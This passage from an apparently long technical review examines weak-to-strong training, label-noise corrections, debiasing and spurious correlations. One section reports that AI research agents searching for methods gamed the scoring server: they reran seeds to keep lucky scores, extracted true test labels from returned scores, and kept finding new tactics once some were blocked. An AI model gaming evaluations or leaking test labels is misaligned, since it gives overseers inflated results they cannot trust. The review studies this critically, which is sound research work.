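| Eye photographs, errors by health workers | Plain cross-entropy | 61.5 | 59.4 | 46.4 |
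| | Symmetric cross-entropy | 58.9 | 55.1 | 56.0 |

Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which selects low-loss examples for the other. With random label errors, it appears to beat plain training by 30 points at the end of the run. If both methods use noisy validation labels to decide when to stop, plain training leads by about five points. That lead is uncertain because Co-teaching's validated score varied by about five points between seeds, but the 30-point gain clearly disappears. The gain arose because the baseline kept training long after it had begun to memorize wrong labels. A smaller reversal also occurs on the eye photographs, where the label errors were not added deliberately.

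In the middle comparison, where the errors depended on the image, Co-teaching was ahead by 13 points or more under all three rules, so better stopping doesn't explain its advantage. However, it was given the known error rate, which it uses to decide how many examples to keep, and Ma and colleagues note that this rate is rarely available in practice. Noisy validation can also hurt performance. On a set of chest X-rays, plain training scored 34.3% with noisy validation, compared with 37.1% for the last epochs and 43.1% for the best one.

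An under-tuned baseline can also exaggerate gains in work without label noise. Lafrance (2026), in *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities*, describes an early version of a benchmark in which a new classification pipeline beat an untuned linear classifier by 41 percentage points on three audio datasets. Those gains disappeared once the baselines included a well-tuned standard method on the same features. Lafrance also found that, on 35 datasets, the pipeline matched or beat the baseline 94% of the time when its version was chosen using the test set, but 77% when it was chosen using a proper validation set.

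Naive weak-to-strong fine-tuning is especially vulnerable to this problem because nothing in it prevents training for too long. A correction that merely slows the student's imitation of the weak teacher will beat a naive student trained for too long, even though it adds nothing over one trained for the right number of steps. The naive student therefore needs its own search over learning rates and training lengths before anyone can attribute the difference to a new loss.

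Both methods should also get the same number of tries. Xu and colleagues tried six settings for the confidence loss. If all six were only as good as naive fine-tuning and the PGR noise were 0.05, the best would still look about 0.06 better than a single naive run. If both methods get six tries and have similar noise, the luck largely cancels in the difference between them, although both PGRs are still too high. The number of tries should include abandoned variants as well as the settings in the final table, and it can become very large when AI agents run the search.

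A sweep could legitimately use true labels by choosing each method's settings on all datasets but one and scoring the student on the one left out. Repeating this for each of 21 datasets would give every method 21 scores without using the target dataset's own labels to select anything. A developer with many solved tasks and one unsolved task is in the same position, but the procedure works only if the unsolved task resembles the others. A developer who followed it on OpenAI's text datasets would have chosen the confidence loss, which would then have failed on reward modelling.

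## What happens when AI agents search for methods using the recovery score?

Choosing methods by their scores on true labels becomes riskier as the number of attempts grows, and AI agents can make many attempts. Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a weak-to-strong problem and a server that returned the PGR of anything they submitted. In five days, the agents raised PGR on a set of chat replies to 0.97. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning older methods on the same data. This difference of 74 percentage points is larger than any gain OpenAI reported for the confidence loss, but true labels guided the search that produced it.

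### Three tasks and the tuned baselines

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model without chat training. All three tasks ask for a choice between two answers, and each has a second test set from a different or harder source:

- **Chat preference.** The model decides which of two replies is better. The training data come from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the second test set from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.
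- **Maths.** The model decides whether a solution is correct. The second test set uses problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school competition.
- **Coding.** The model decides whether a program solves a problem. It trains on easy to medium problems, and the second test set contains harder ones.

The researchers tuned four older methods. One was naive fine-tuning, and another trained the student only on labels the supervisor was confident about. The third, unsupervised elicitation, started from the answers the student gave before any training on the task. The fourth used reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. As a fifth baseline, the researchers gave the untrained student an optimised prompt. They didn't include the confidence loss, so the study doesn't test OpenAI's main correction.

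Most baselines scored around 0.2, and the best result on chat preference was 0.23. Wen and colleagues show the individual scores for each dataset, with standard errors, only in a chart. Anthropic describes a later score of 0.47 on coding as double the human baseline, so the best older method probably scored about 0.23 on coding too.

Naive fine-tuning may have been the best of the older methods on chat preference. In the charts of the agents' progress, a grey square marks the human result. One caption describes it as an implementation of the method from Burns and colleagues, and another describes what seems to be the same square as the strongest human baseline. If both captions are accurate, no correction beat naive fine-tuning, even after a week of tuning. The captions may be loosely worded, but most scores were close to 0.2, so any advantage over naive fine-tuning was probably small.

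### How the agents searched

Each agent worked in its own computing environment and started from the researchers' baseline code. Each was given a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the data, and the agents shared findings and code. In a separate run without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, mainly self-training, and reached a little under three times the human score.

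The main search took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have spent 112 hours. The researchers were also refining four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The result therefore compares a long search for new methods with a short search over existing ones, much as a method paper does.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. None of them is the one that scored 0.97.

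| Method | What it does | PGR on chat preference |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution strategy | Favors examples on which the supervisor and a probe of the student agree, then adjusts the student until its answers are confident and don't depend on the order of the replies | 0.93 |
| EM Posterior | Replaces weak labels with estimates that combine both models' opinions | 0.78 |
| Overlap Density | Trains on the half of the examples that best fit the student's representations | 0.75 |
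| MDL Curriculum | Trains on the supervisor's most confident half, then on everything at half the learning rate | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Relabels the data with the student's help and softens the labels that are hardest to learn | 0.62 |

The first method also averages the predictions of 16 students and shows each student the replies in both orders. This averaging would probably help a naive student too, so part of the method's score may not come from handling wrong labels.

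The MDL Curriculum trains in two stages. The first resembles the confident-label baseline, and the second resembles naive fine-tuning. Neither baseline scored above 0.23 by itself, so the curriculum's score of 0.68 is surprising. Either the order of training matters a great deal, or much of the gain came from details that the agents refined through repeated scoring.

### A model of the supervisor's mistakes

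EM Posterior treats each weak label as a noisy version of the true label. It estimates how often the weak labels are wrong for each true class, then uses those error rates to infer the probable true label.

The method first asks the untrained student which reply it prefers. It might use three wordings of the question and both orders of the replies, which gives six answers. Together they provide a prior probability π that the first reply is better. Let T be the probability that the supervisor picks the first reply when it really is better, and F the probability that it picks the first reply when it is worse. If the supervisor picks the second reply, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the first is better after all:

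π(1 − T) / [π(1 − T) + (1 − π)(1 − F)]

Suppose the student gives the first reply a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor picks the second. The new label depends on how reliable the supervisor is on examples of this kind:

| Supervisor's reliability | T | F | New label for the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

A reliable supervisor overrides the student's prediction, while an unreliable one barely changes it. OpenAI's product target also multiplies the two models' probabilities, but it uses the supervisor's confidence without adjusting it for the supervisor's reliability.

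The method calculates T and F for each example from the supervisor's confidence, the average and spread of the student's six answers, and whether the two models agree. It can therefore learn that the supervisor is less reliable on some examples than on others.

Without true labels, the method can't count the supervisor's mistakes directly. Under the model, the supervisor picks the first reply with probability πT + (1 − π)F, and the method chooses the T and F that make the observed weak labels most probable. The student's prior is then the only independent evidence about the truth, so where the student is confidently wrong, the method will tend to count the supervisor's correct labels as errors.

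The method adjusts how confident the new labels are, then fine-tunes the student on them. It then re-estimates the channel using the trained student's predictions and recalculates the labels. It runs this cycle, known as expectation maximisation (EM), twice. The final student answers each test question in the ordinary way, so the score of 0.78 doesn't depend on averaging several models.

### Selecting examples with the student's own representations

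Overlap Density keeps the weak labels as they are and chooses which examples to train on. Shin and colleagues had already used the name for the share of examples that contain both easy and hard patterns. The agents' version takes the student's activations for each example and combines four scores:

1. How well a logistic probe predicts the weak label, when the probe has trained only on other parts of the data.
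2. The share of the example's nearest neighbours that have the same weak label.
3. How close those neighbours are, which favors examples in crowded regions.
4. How near the supervisor's confidence is to a moderate level, with the ideal at about 89% for either answer.

The method puts the four scores on a common scale, adds them with adjustable weights and keeps the highest-scoring half of the examples, balanced across classes. The fourth score penalises labels that are too uncertain or too confident, on the theory that extreme confidence may indicate a shortcut.

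The first two scores are similar to the probes EleutherAI used for filtering, which made students worse overall. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results.

| | EleutherAI's filters | Overlap Density |
|---|---|---|
| Share of data dropped | 10%, or more on seven datasets with TopoFilter | 50% |
| Selection rule | One probe or filter at a time | Four scores combined |
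| Data for the logistic probe | Includes the examples it judges | Excludes the examples it judges |
| Class balancing | None described | Yes |
| Student it had to beat | One trained with the confidence loss | Tuned baselines without the confidence loss |
| Task | 21 varied text datasets | One set of chat preferences |
| Use of true-label scores | One combination of settings for all datasets | Unlimited scoring on the target dataset |

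The share of data dropped could matter a lot. In the earlier example, a quarter of the weak labels were wrong. A filter that dropped 10% of the data lowered the error rate only to about 22%, even though half of the dropped labels were wrong. A less precise filter that drops 50% of the data lowers the error rate to 15%, even if only 35% of the dropped labels are wrong. A mediocre probe can therefore clean the data substantially if it discards enough.

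The choice of which examples to drop must matter as well as the number dropped, because the confident-label baseline also discards examples and scored no more than 0.23. A probe that has already seen an example's label can partly reproduce it, which hides some mistakes. The agents used separate data, which may have produced a better filter.

The task is another plausible cause. OpenAI's confidence thresholding helped only when the weak labels were poor. If the small Qwen model judges chat replies only somewhat better than chance, aggressive filtering could help more here than on most of EleutherAI's datasets. An advantage limited to chat replies would also have had little effect on EleutherAI's overall result.

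Class balancing is the least likely explanation. A filter that drops more of one class can bias the student towards the other and lower its accuracy. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the study's released code, confirms that the study calculates PGR from accuracy. But EleutherAI measured ROC AUC, which doesn't change if the student shifts uniformly towards one answer, and dropping a tenth of the data can't unbalance the classes by much.

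The agents' access to scores could account for part of the difference even if the method is sound. They could adjust the weights of the four signals, the number of neighbours and the layer to suit one dataset. Overlap Density is also one of the successes from a long search. EleutherAI looked at true-label scores too, but it needed settings that worked across 21 datasets. Running Overlap Density with fixed settings on those datasets, once dropping 10% and once dropping 50%, would help separate the effect of the method from that of the search.

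### The test set became a validation set

Wen and colleagues removed the true labels from the agents' computers but let the agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. They acknowledge that this unlimited scoring turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Some also used the returned scores to recover information about the true labels of individual test examples.

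Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten across hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and continued the same behaviour. None of the researchers had predicted these tactics, and when they changed the set-up to block some, the agents found others.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the test. Disqualifying them doesn't remove ordinary selection, because an agent that follows the rules still uses each score to decide what to try next, and the reported 0.97 is the highest score from the whole search.

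Luck alone can't explain the gain from 0.23 to 0.97. If the noise in PGR has a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 1,000 equally good attempts would overstate the true value by only about 0.16 on average. But the agents also had a thousand chances to find settings that really suit this dataset and these models, and a user without true labels would not have those chances.

The maths and coding datasets also allowed shortcuts that use neither the weak labels nor the student's knowledge. On maths, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and on coding, agents could run the programs to see whether they worked. Methods that used these shortcuts also scored well on the second test sets, so testing on data from a different source didn't expose them. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the search on chat preference and kept the other two tasks for later checks.

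### Do the methods work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chat search to maths and coding, allowing changes only to the hyperparameters. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding. It relies heavily on the untrained student's own answers, which were much less accurate on coding.

The score of 0.94 is the strongest evidence that the agents found something more general than a set of lucky choices. Only two methods went through this test, so there was little room to pick a winner afterwards. However, using true labels to choose the new hyperparameters could have raised the scores, and Wen and colleagues don't say whether this happened. The second maths test set draws on an exam with only 30 problems a year. Solutions to the same problem tend to be similarly easy or hard to judge, so the score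 is less precise than the number of solutions suggests.

The researchers tested EM Posterior at larger scale on chat preferences, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the student, using Anthropic's own training system. Their best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

Wen and colleagues attribute this to the student's prior. They asked the model for a one-word choice between two replies, and its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. If π is 0.5 and the supervisor is 75% reliable, the formula gives the first reply a probability of 0.25 when the supervisor prefers the second. The supervisor's choice doesn't change, so the method reduces to training on softened weak labels. The model might express clearer preferences if it could reason before choosing, but the researchers haven't tried this.

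Wen and colleagues identify the method in this production trial as the label model that scored 0.78, and they describe no production trial of the method that scored 0.97. However, Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective one, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method failed in production.

### Responses since April 2026

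No outside group seems to have published a replication. The code and data are public, but SourcePulse notes that the simplest way to run the agents locally may let them reach the true labels. A replication would have to isolate the agents from those labels.

Outside researchers have mostly discussed what kind of evidence the study provides. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, cite it as an example of agents optimising a safety metric. They argue that people must still judge whether such results hold outside the experiment and whether the agents have improved the metric without improving what it is meant to measure. For a weak-to-strong method, that means checking whether a high PGR comes from better use of the weak labels or from a quirk of the test.

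*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classes the study as a task with automatic scoring and calls its human comparison "bounded". In the paper's own experiment, agents spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers, without a score to improve. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

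*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the closest thing to a follow-up and comes from an overlapping team. Its agents trained models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The study corrects several weaknesses in the earlier design, though it doesn't replicate the weak-to-strong result. Agents submit a trained model and never see the test examples. A monitor reads their code before scoring, and each agent has to describe its method before it sees the result. The score combines three to five benchmarks, and the researchers hold back a further benchmark that the agents don't know about.

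For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The weak-to-strong search optimised a single dataset too, so its success on maths is more notable and its weaker results on coding and Sonnet 4 are less surprising. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that their comparison with human ideas favours the agents, because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

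## Do these comparisons test the systematic errors that debiasing is meant to remove?

In the main experiments by OpenAI, EleutherAI and Anthropic, the supervisor was a small language model that made mistakes because its ability was limited. The researchers did not plant a particular error for a method to remove. These comparisons therefore test debiasing only if small models make systematic errors on ordinary datasets and larger models learn those errors.

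Small models do make such errors. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned TinyBERT, a model with four million parameters, on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They examined 1,000 training examples on which the model was confidently wrong. It had predicted a contradiction in 46% of them, and nearly all of those contained a negation such as "not". It had predicted that one sentence followed from the other in 51%, and in most of those the sentences shared at least five words. OpenAI's text datasets include similar inference tasks, but EleutherAI's supervisor had over a hundred times as many parameters as TinyBERT, so it probably relied less on such crude cues.

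It is less clear that students learn these errors. OpenAI's naively fine-tuned students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, but the largest students copied the fewest, which left the least imitation for a debiasing method to prevent.

A model can also score well on an ordinary test set while relying on a shortcut. BERT-base, a larger model that Sanh and colleagues trained on true labels, scored 84.5% on MNLI but only 26.7% on the HANS examples where two sentences share most of their words and one doesn't follow from the other. If the ceiling model in a weak-to-strong experiment, which is also trained on true labels, relies on the same shortcut as the supervisor, removing that shortcut does little to raise a method's PGR.

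### Simulated supervisors with different errors

Burns and colleagues studied the pattern of errors in an appendix. They started from true labels and flipped enough of them to match a real weak supervisor's error rate. In different versions, they flipped the labels of random examples, the longest texts, the shortest texts, the examples where the ceiling model was least confident, or those it got right with the most confidence. Recovery varied widely between versions, although all the label sets were equally accurate.

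Students also learned errors on the longest texts much faster than they learned a real weak supervisor's mistakes. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

How quickly the student learns a length rule matters for the confidence loss, which gives the student's own predictions little weight at the start of training. If the student has learned the rule by the time those predictions reach full weight, the loss reinforces it.

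In a simpler experiment, Burns and colleagues made sure that the student could reproduce its supervisor exactly. They took a medium-sized model's activations on SciQ science questions and gave the supervisor only the first few for each question. The student, a linear classifier, could use all of them. It was only slightly more accurate than its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right. When the labels instead contained the same number of random errors, the student became substantially more accurate than the labels.

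They also combined the two kinds of error by adding random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 activations. The student reached roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, having filtered out the random errors and kept the ones it could learn.

The most extreme experiment wrote the weak label into each prompt, which made imitation trivial. Average PGR was close to zero for both naive fine-tuning and the confidence loss, the most successful correction in OpenAI's study. On the original tasks, naive fine-tuning had averaged about 0.2 and the confidence loss about 0.8. The confidence loss still achieved some recovery on several tasks in this test.

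Research on label noise supports the same point. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) created 90 test settings from three datasets by damaging the inputs, for example with blur or missing values, and having a group of classifiers label them. Co-teaching and another popular noise-handling method failed in ways they did not when unreliable labellers made errors at similar rates. A method's average performance on ordinary datasets can't show how it will handle a different pattern of errors.

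### How product-of-experts training removes a known bias

Product-of-experts training is the simplest method that Clark and colleagues used, which fits the product of the main model's and a bias-only model's predictions to the labels. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding log-odds. If the main model's log-odds for yes are m and the bias model's are b, the product gives yes the probability σ(m + b), where σ converts log-odds to a probability. For a label y, the gradient of the loss with respect to m is

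σ(m + b) − y

Suppose the bias model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and the main model gives it 0.5. If the label is "yes", the gradient is −0.05, compared with −0.5 in ordinary training, so the main model learns little from the example. If the label is "no", the gradient is 0.95 instead of 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on the examples that the bias model gets wrong, which the main model must learn to predict some other way.

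Researchers can train the bias model before the main model or alongside it. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) trains both at once, but prevents the bias model's loss from changing the parts the two models share, so that the main model doesn't learn the bias through them.

Sanh and colleagues showed that the method can work without anyone specifying the bias. They used TinyBERT as the bias model, on the theory that a model with so little capacity learns mainly shortcuts. BERT-base's accuracy on the difficult HANS examples rose from 26.7% to 56.4%. But its accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.4% on MNLI, and from 98.1% to 81.1% on the HANS examples where the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer. The HANS scores varied by several points between runs, but the gain on the difficult examples was much larger.

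This seems promising for weak-to-strong training, which already has a small model with unknown biases. But Sanh and colleagues had true labels, so the main model could learn where TinyBERT was wrong. In weak-to-strong training, the labels come from the small model, so they can't be used to identify its errors in the same way.

### Why the bias model must learn the errors and not the truth

Let the weak label's log-odds be w. Cross-entropy is smallest when the product matches the weak label, so that m + b = w. The best student therefore has

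m = w − b

If the bias model reproduces the weak labels exactly, b equals w and m is 0 on every example. The student then gives every answer equal probability, or one half each when there are two. This student has learned nothing, but its loss is lower than that of a student that predicted the true labels.

Hardening the weak labels to yes or no avoids this result but doesn't help. If the bias model gives every label a probability of 0.9, each example still pushes the student towards the supervisor's answer, and the method becomes a weaker form of naive fine-tuning.

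For the method to work, the bias model has to capture the supervisor's errors and leave out what the supervisor knows. Take a long, positive review and a supervisor that tends to answer no to long texts. Suppose the content contributes +2 to the supervisor's log-odds and the length contributes −3. The total is −1, which gives a weak label of 0.27. The student's best prediction depends on what the bias model has learned:

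| The bias model captures | Its log-odds | Student's log-odds | Student's probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | −3 | +2 | 0.88 |
| Length and content | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Content only | +2 | −3 | 0.05 |

The last row is the worst outcome because, if the bias model learns the truth, the method removes the truth from the student's training and leaves only the supervisor's error.

A researcher who suspects that text length causes the supervisor's errors can give the bias model only the length of each text. This should work approximately if long texts push the supervisor towards one answer. It would not work for OpenAI's simulated length errors, which reverse the correct answer on long texts. If half of those texts should be labeled yes, half will still be labeled yes after every label is flipped, so length alone doesn't predict the label. The bias model would output 0.5, and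 the student's training would be the same as naive fine-tuning.

Using a still smaller model to identify the bias carries another risk. *Guide the Learner* (2023) points out that an example isn't necessarily biased just because a bias model predicts it correctly, so product-of-experts training can suppress useful examples. With weak labels, it can also emphasise mislabelled ones. Suppose the supervisor is right 75% of the time, the smaller model is right 65% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. About 85% of the weak labels are correct where the two models agree, but only about 62% are where they disagree. The method would give more weight to the examples where they disagree, whose labels are less reliable.

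Weak labels can't reveal the bias by themselves. Li and Cai point out that adding any pattern to the true answers and subtracting it from the supervisor's errors leaves the supervisor's labels unchanged. They construct two cases with the same inputs, supervisors and students, but different true answers. In one, a student's squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher. No amount of unlabeled data can distinguish the cases. A method needs further information, such as some true labels, knowledge of the shortcut or an assumption about what the pretrained student already represents.

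No published weak-to-strong study appears to have tested product-of-experts debiasing. The method is still used where true labels are available, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

OpenAI's product target doesn't fill this gap, despite the similar name. It trains the student towards the product of the two models' probabilities, which was 0.63 in the earlier example with a weak label of 0.3 and a student at 0.8. Product-of-experts training with the supervisor as the bias model would compute the same 0.63 but compare it with the weak label, which would move the student down until it reached 0.5. The product target adds the supervisor's prediction to the student's, while product-of-experts training leaves the student to learn only what the bias model doesn't already predict. The product target's poor results are therefore no evidence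 against product-of-experts debiasing.

### Spurious correlations

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on systematic errors. They studied image tasks in which an irrelevant feature, such as the background, usually predicts the right answer. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, but a minority of images break this pattern. The researchers varied the share of minority images in the supervisor's training data and, separately, in the student's.

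Their theory covers linear regression on fixed features. In the simplest case, the student and supervisor represent the irrelevant feature in unrelated ways, and the student has plenty of weakly labeled data. The errors that come from the spurious correlation are then proportional to

supervisor: (test share − supervisor's share)²

student: (student's share − supervisor's share)²

where each share is the proportion of minority examples in that dataset. If the student's share matches the supervisor's, the student's error from this source disappears. The reason is that a regression is most accurate near the average of its own training data. The student learns the supervisor's average behavior over the student's data, so a different mix of examples takes that average to a point where the supervisor is less accurate.

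Suppose the supervisor's share is 0.4, the student's is 0.1 and the test set is balanced. The supervisor's error from the correlation is proportional to 0.01 and the student's to 0.09. The student still has less error from random noise, but if the groups look different enough to the supervisor, the student does worse overall, and more weakly labeled data would not solve the problem.

Experiments on four image datasets agreed with the main prediction. When the supervisor had trained on highly unbalanced data, a student trained on equally unbalanced data outperformed it, and the gain shrank as the student's data became more balanced. Collecting balanced data for the student therefore made weak-to-strong training less effective, even though it seems like an obvious way to reduce bias.

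Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no labels for the minority group. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they retrain the student with generalised cross-entropy on the weak labels of the examples it is most confident about. This raised average accuracy over naive training in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative improvements of 4% to 12% across the four datasets. Accuracy on the worst-performing group improved by 21% on Waterbirds and by 4% and 8% on the two other datasets that have such a group.

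In Liu and colleagues' ablations, replacing generalised cross-entropy with the ordinary loss lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.5 points, and using all the data instead of selected examples lowered it by 2.7 to 5.1. OpenAI had found no benefit from generalised cross-entropy on its ordinary datasets. The two results are compatible, because a loss that gives less weight to implausible labels helps more when those labels contain errors the student would otherwise learn. But Liu and colleagues also selected examples and trained only a final layer on frozen image features, so the difference may not come from the errors alone.

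The remedy is closer to noise handling than to debiasing, since it doesn't model the spurious feature. When the supervisor is biased and the student's data are balanced, the selection tends to drop minority examples. By the theory above, this helps because it brings the student's data closer to the supervisor's, not because it corrects the supervisor's bias. Worst-group results also improved, although dropping minority examples might be expected to hurt them.

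### Supervisors working on unfamiliar data

A supervisor can also make systematic errors because it learned its task on different data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tests this, for example by having supervisors trained on medical images from one group of hospitals label images from another. The naive student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image damage, such as blur or noise.

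The study's proposed method, RAVEN, combines several supervisors. It first trains the student on examples where all the supervisors agree, weighting each supervisor equally. It then alternates between updating the weights and updating the student, giving more weight to supervisors whose labels the student fits more easily. The first stage reduces the risk that the weights shift toward whichever supervisor the untrained student most resembles.

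The table averages accuracy under shift over three image datasets and over five text comparisons, which use product reviews and medical exam questions.

| Method | Supervisors | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor alone | 1 | 45.6 | 50.5 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 1 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| Confidence loss | 1 | 47.2 | 52.0 |
| Adaptive confidence loss | 1 | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Bootstrapping | 1 | 48.5 | 51.9 |
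| Equal-weight ensemble | 3 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| RAVEN | 3 | 52.0 | 53.4 |
| Strong ceiling | None | 84.1 | 56.5 |

The confidence loss made little difference on average and beat naive fine-tuning in only one of the five text comparisons. On images, no method came near the ceiling, and RAVEN's average PGR was 16%. The study describes this as a 55% improvement over the ensemble, whose PGR was 10%, and RAVEN's lead in accuracy was 2.3 points. The ensemble is the fairest baseline because it uses the same number of supervisors as RAVEN.

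In RAVEN's main experiments, the three supervisors differ only in their random seeds. They learned from the same data, so they probably share many systematic errors. Reweighting can favor the most reliable supervisor, but it can't correct a mistake that all three make. The initial stage may reinforce such mistakes because it counts unanimous errors as easy examples.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) moved the shift to the test data. They trained supervisors and students on one set of chatbot preferences and tested them on others that differed in, for example, prompts, reply styles and annotators. They used six datasets, two model families and three seeds. Besides the naive and confidence-loss students, they tested two other methods. In SEAM, the strong model explains the choice between replies before the weak model labels them. ANCHOR, their own method,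 penalises the student when its internal representations move away from those of the pretrained model.

The next table gives the average gap to the strong ceiling in percentage points. The last column shows how much of the gap on new datasets Le and colleagues attribute to weak labels.

| Method | Gap on the training dataset | Gap on new datasets | Part due to weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 1.01 | 6.37 | 1.15 |
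| Confidence loss | 1.56 | 6.27 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | −0.11 | 5.45 | 0.23 |

The naive student nearly matched the ceiling on familiar data but was more than six points below it on new data. Most of that gap did not come from the supervisor, so a poor score under shift does not prove that a student has copied its supervisor's bias. The second-to-last column minus the last is 5.2 points in every row, which is the loss that remains even when the student trains on true labels. Removing every error the student learned from its supervisor would therefore gain only about one point on average.

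Le and colleagues also tried simpler limits on training in one setting, where a Llama student learned from the HelpSteer3 dataset. On new data about helpfulness, the naive student beat its supervisor by 1.5 points. Lowering LoRA's rank raised the margin to 2.9 points and early stopping raised it to 3.8, while ANCHOR reached 8.2. OpenAI had found no benefit from varying LoRA's rank on its ordinary text tasks. One setting is little evidence, but it suggests that tests on familiar data can miss the benefit of keeping a student close to its pretrained state.

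Some of a student's mistakes are not simply copied from its supervisor. Osooli, Batool and colleagues, in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, studied cases where the student was confidently wrong while the supervisor was uncertain. Across four training pipelines, the variance of the student's predictions best predicted these failures. Debiasing against the supervisor would do little here, since there is no confident error to copy. The confidence loss could make these failures worse, because the student's own prediction has the most influence when the weak label is close to one half.

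### When a false cue is more prominent than the truth

Most corrections to naive fine-tuning assume that the truth is prominent in the pretrained student. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested this assumption for related methods that use either no labels or true labels from a much easier task.

In one experiment, Canavan and colleagues had a model choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and added a misleading feature to one of the two at random. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They suggest that agreement lowered accuracy more because the model represents it more prominently.

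No technique worked reliably across the tests. On a set of political statements, nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the statement's accuracy, even though the prompt asked about accuracy. Combining many simple classifiers avoided this error there but not on a set of online comments.

False cues also occur without anyone adding them. In a March 2026 summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the researchers partly blame features such as answer length for poor results in detecting malicious computer commands.

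They tested no weak-to-strong methods and no fine-tuning. Weak labels contain some information about the task, which could steer a student away from a false cue unrelated to the labels. But if the supervisor follows the same cue, the labels and the student's tendencies both favor it. The confidence loss would then preserve the error, and a filter based on the student's activations would tend to keep the examples that contain it.

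### How to read a null result

When a method fails to beat naive fine-tuning on ordinary datasets, the student may have learned few systematic errors, the method may have failed to remove them, or the test set may contain too few affected examples to show a difference. An average score can't show which explanation is right.

An average over many datasets could easily hide a useful debiasing method. Suppose 5 of 21 datasets contain a shortcut that affects 5% of the test examples, and the naive student copies the supervisor's error on 80% of those examples. The shortcut then lowers the student's accuracy by 4 points on each of the five datasets. A debiasing method that halves that loss gains 2 points on those datasets and nothing on the others, so the average gain is about half a point. With the variation assumed in the earlier calculation, a sweep of 21 datasets would often miss a gain that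 small, however many seeds it used.

The null results still suggest that most of the methods OpenAI and EleutherAI tried will help little on similar tasks with errors like those of a small language model. But neither study trained a bias-only model, so their results provide very little evidence about debiasing in the stricter sense.

A direct test would add known kinds of error to the weak labels and confirm that a naive student learns them before testing debiasing. The supervisor could answer no on long texts in one version, reverse its answers on long texts in another, and make errors at random in a third, with the same overall error rate in each. The researchers would score the affected examples separately and give the bias model the right feature, text length, in some runs and an irrelevant one in others. If product-of-experts training failed even when the bias model had the right feature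 and the errors favoured one answer, that would be real evidence against it.
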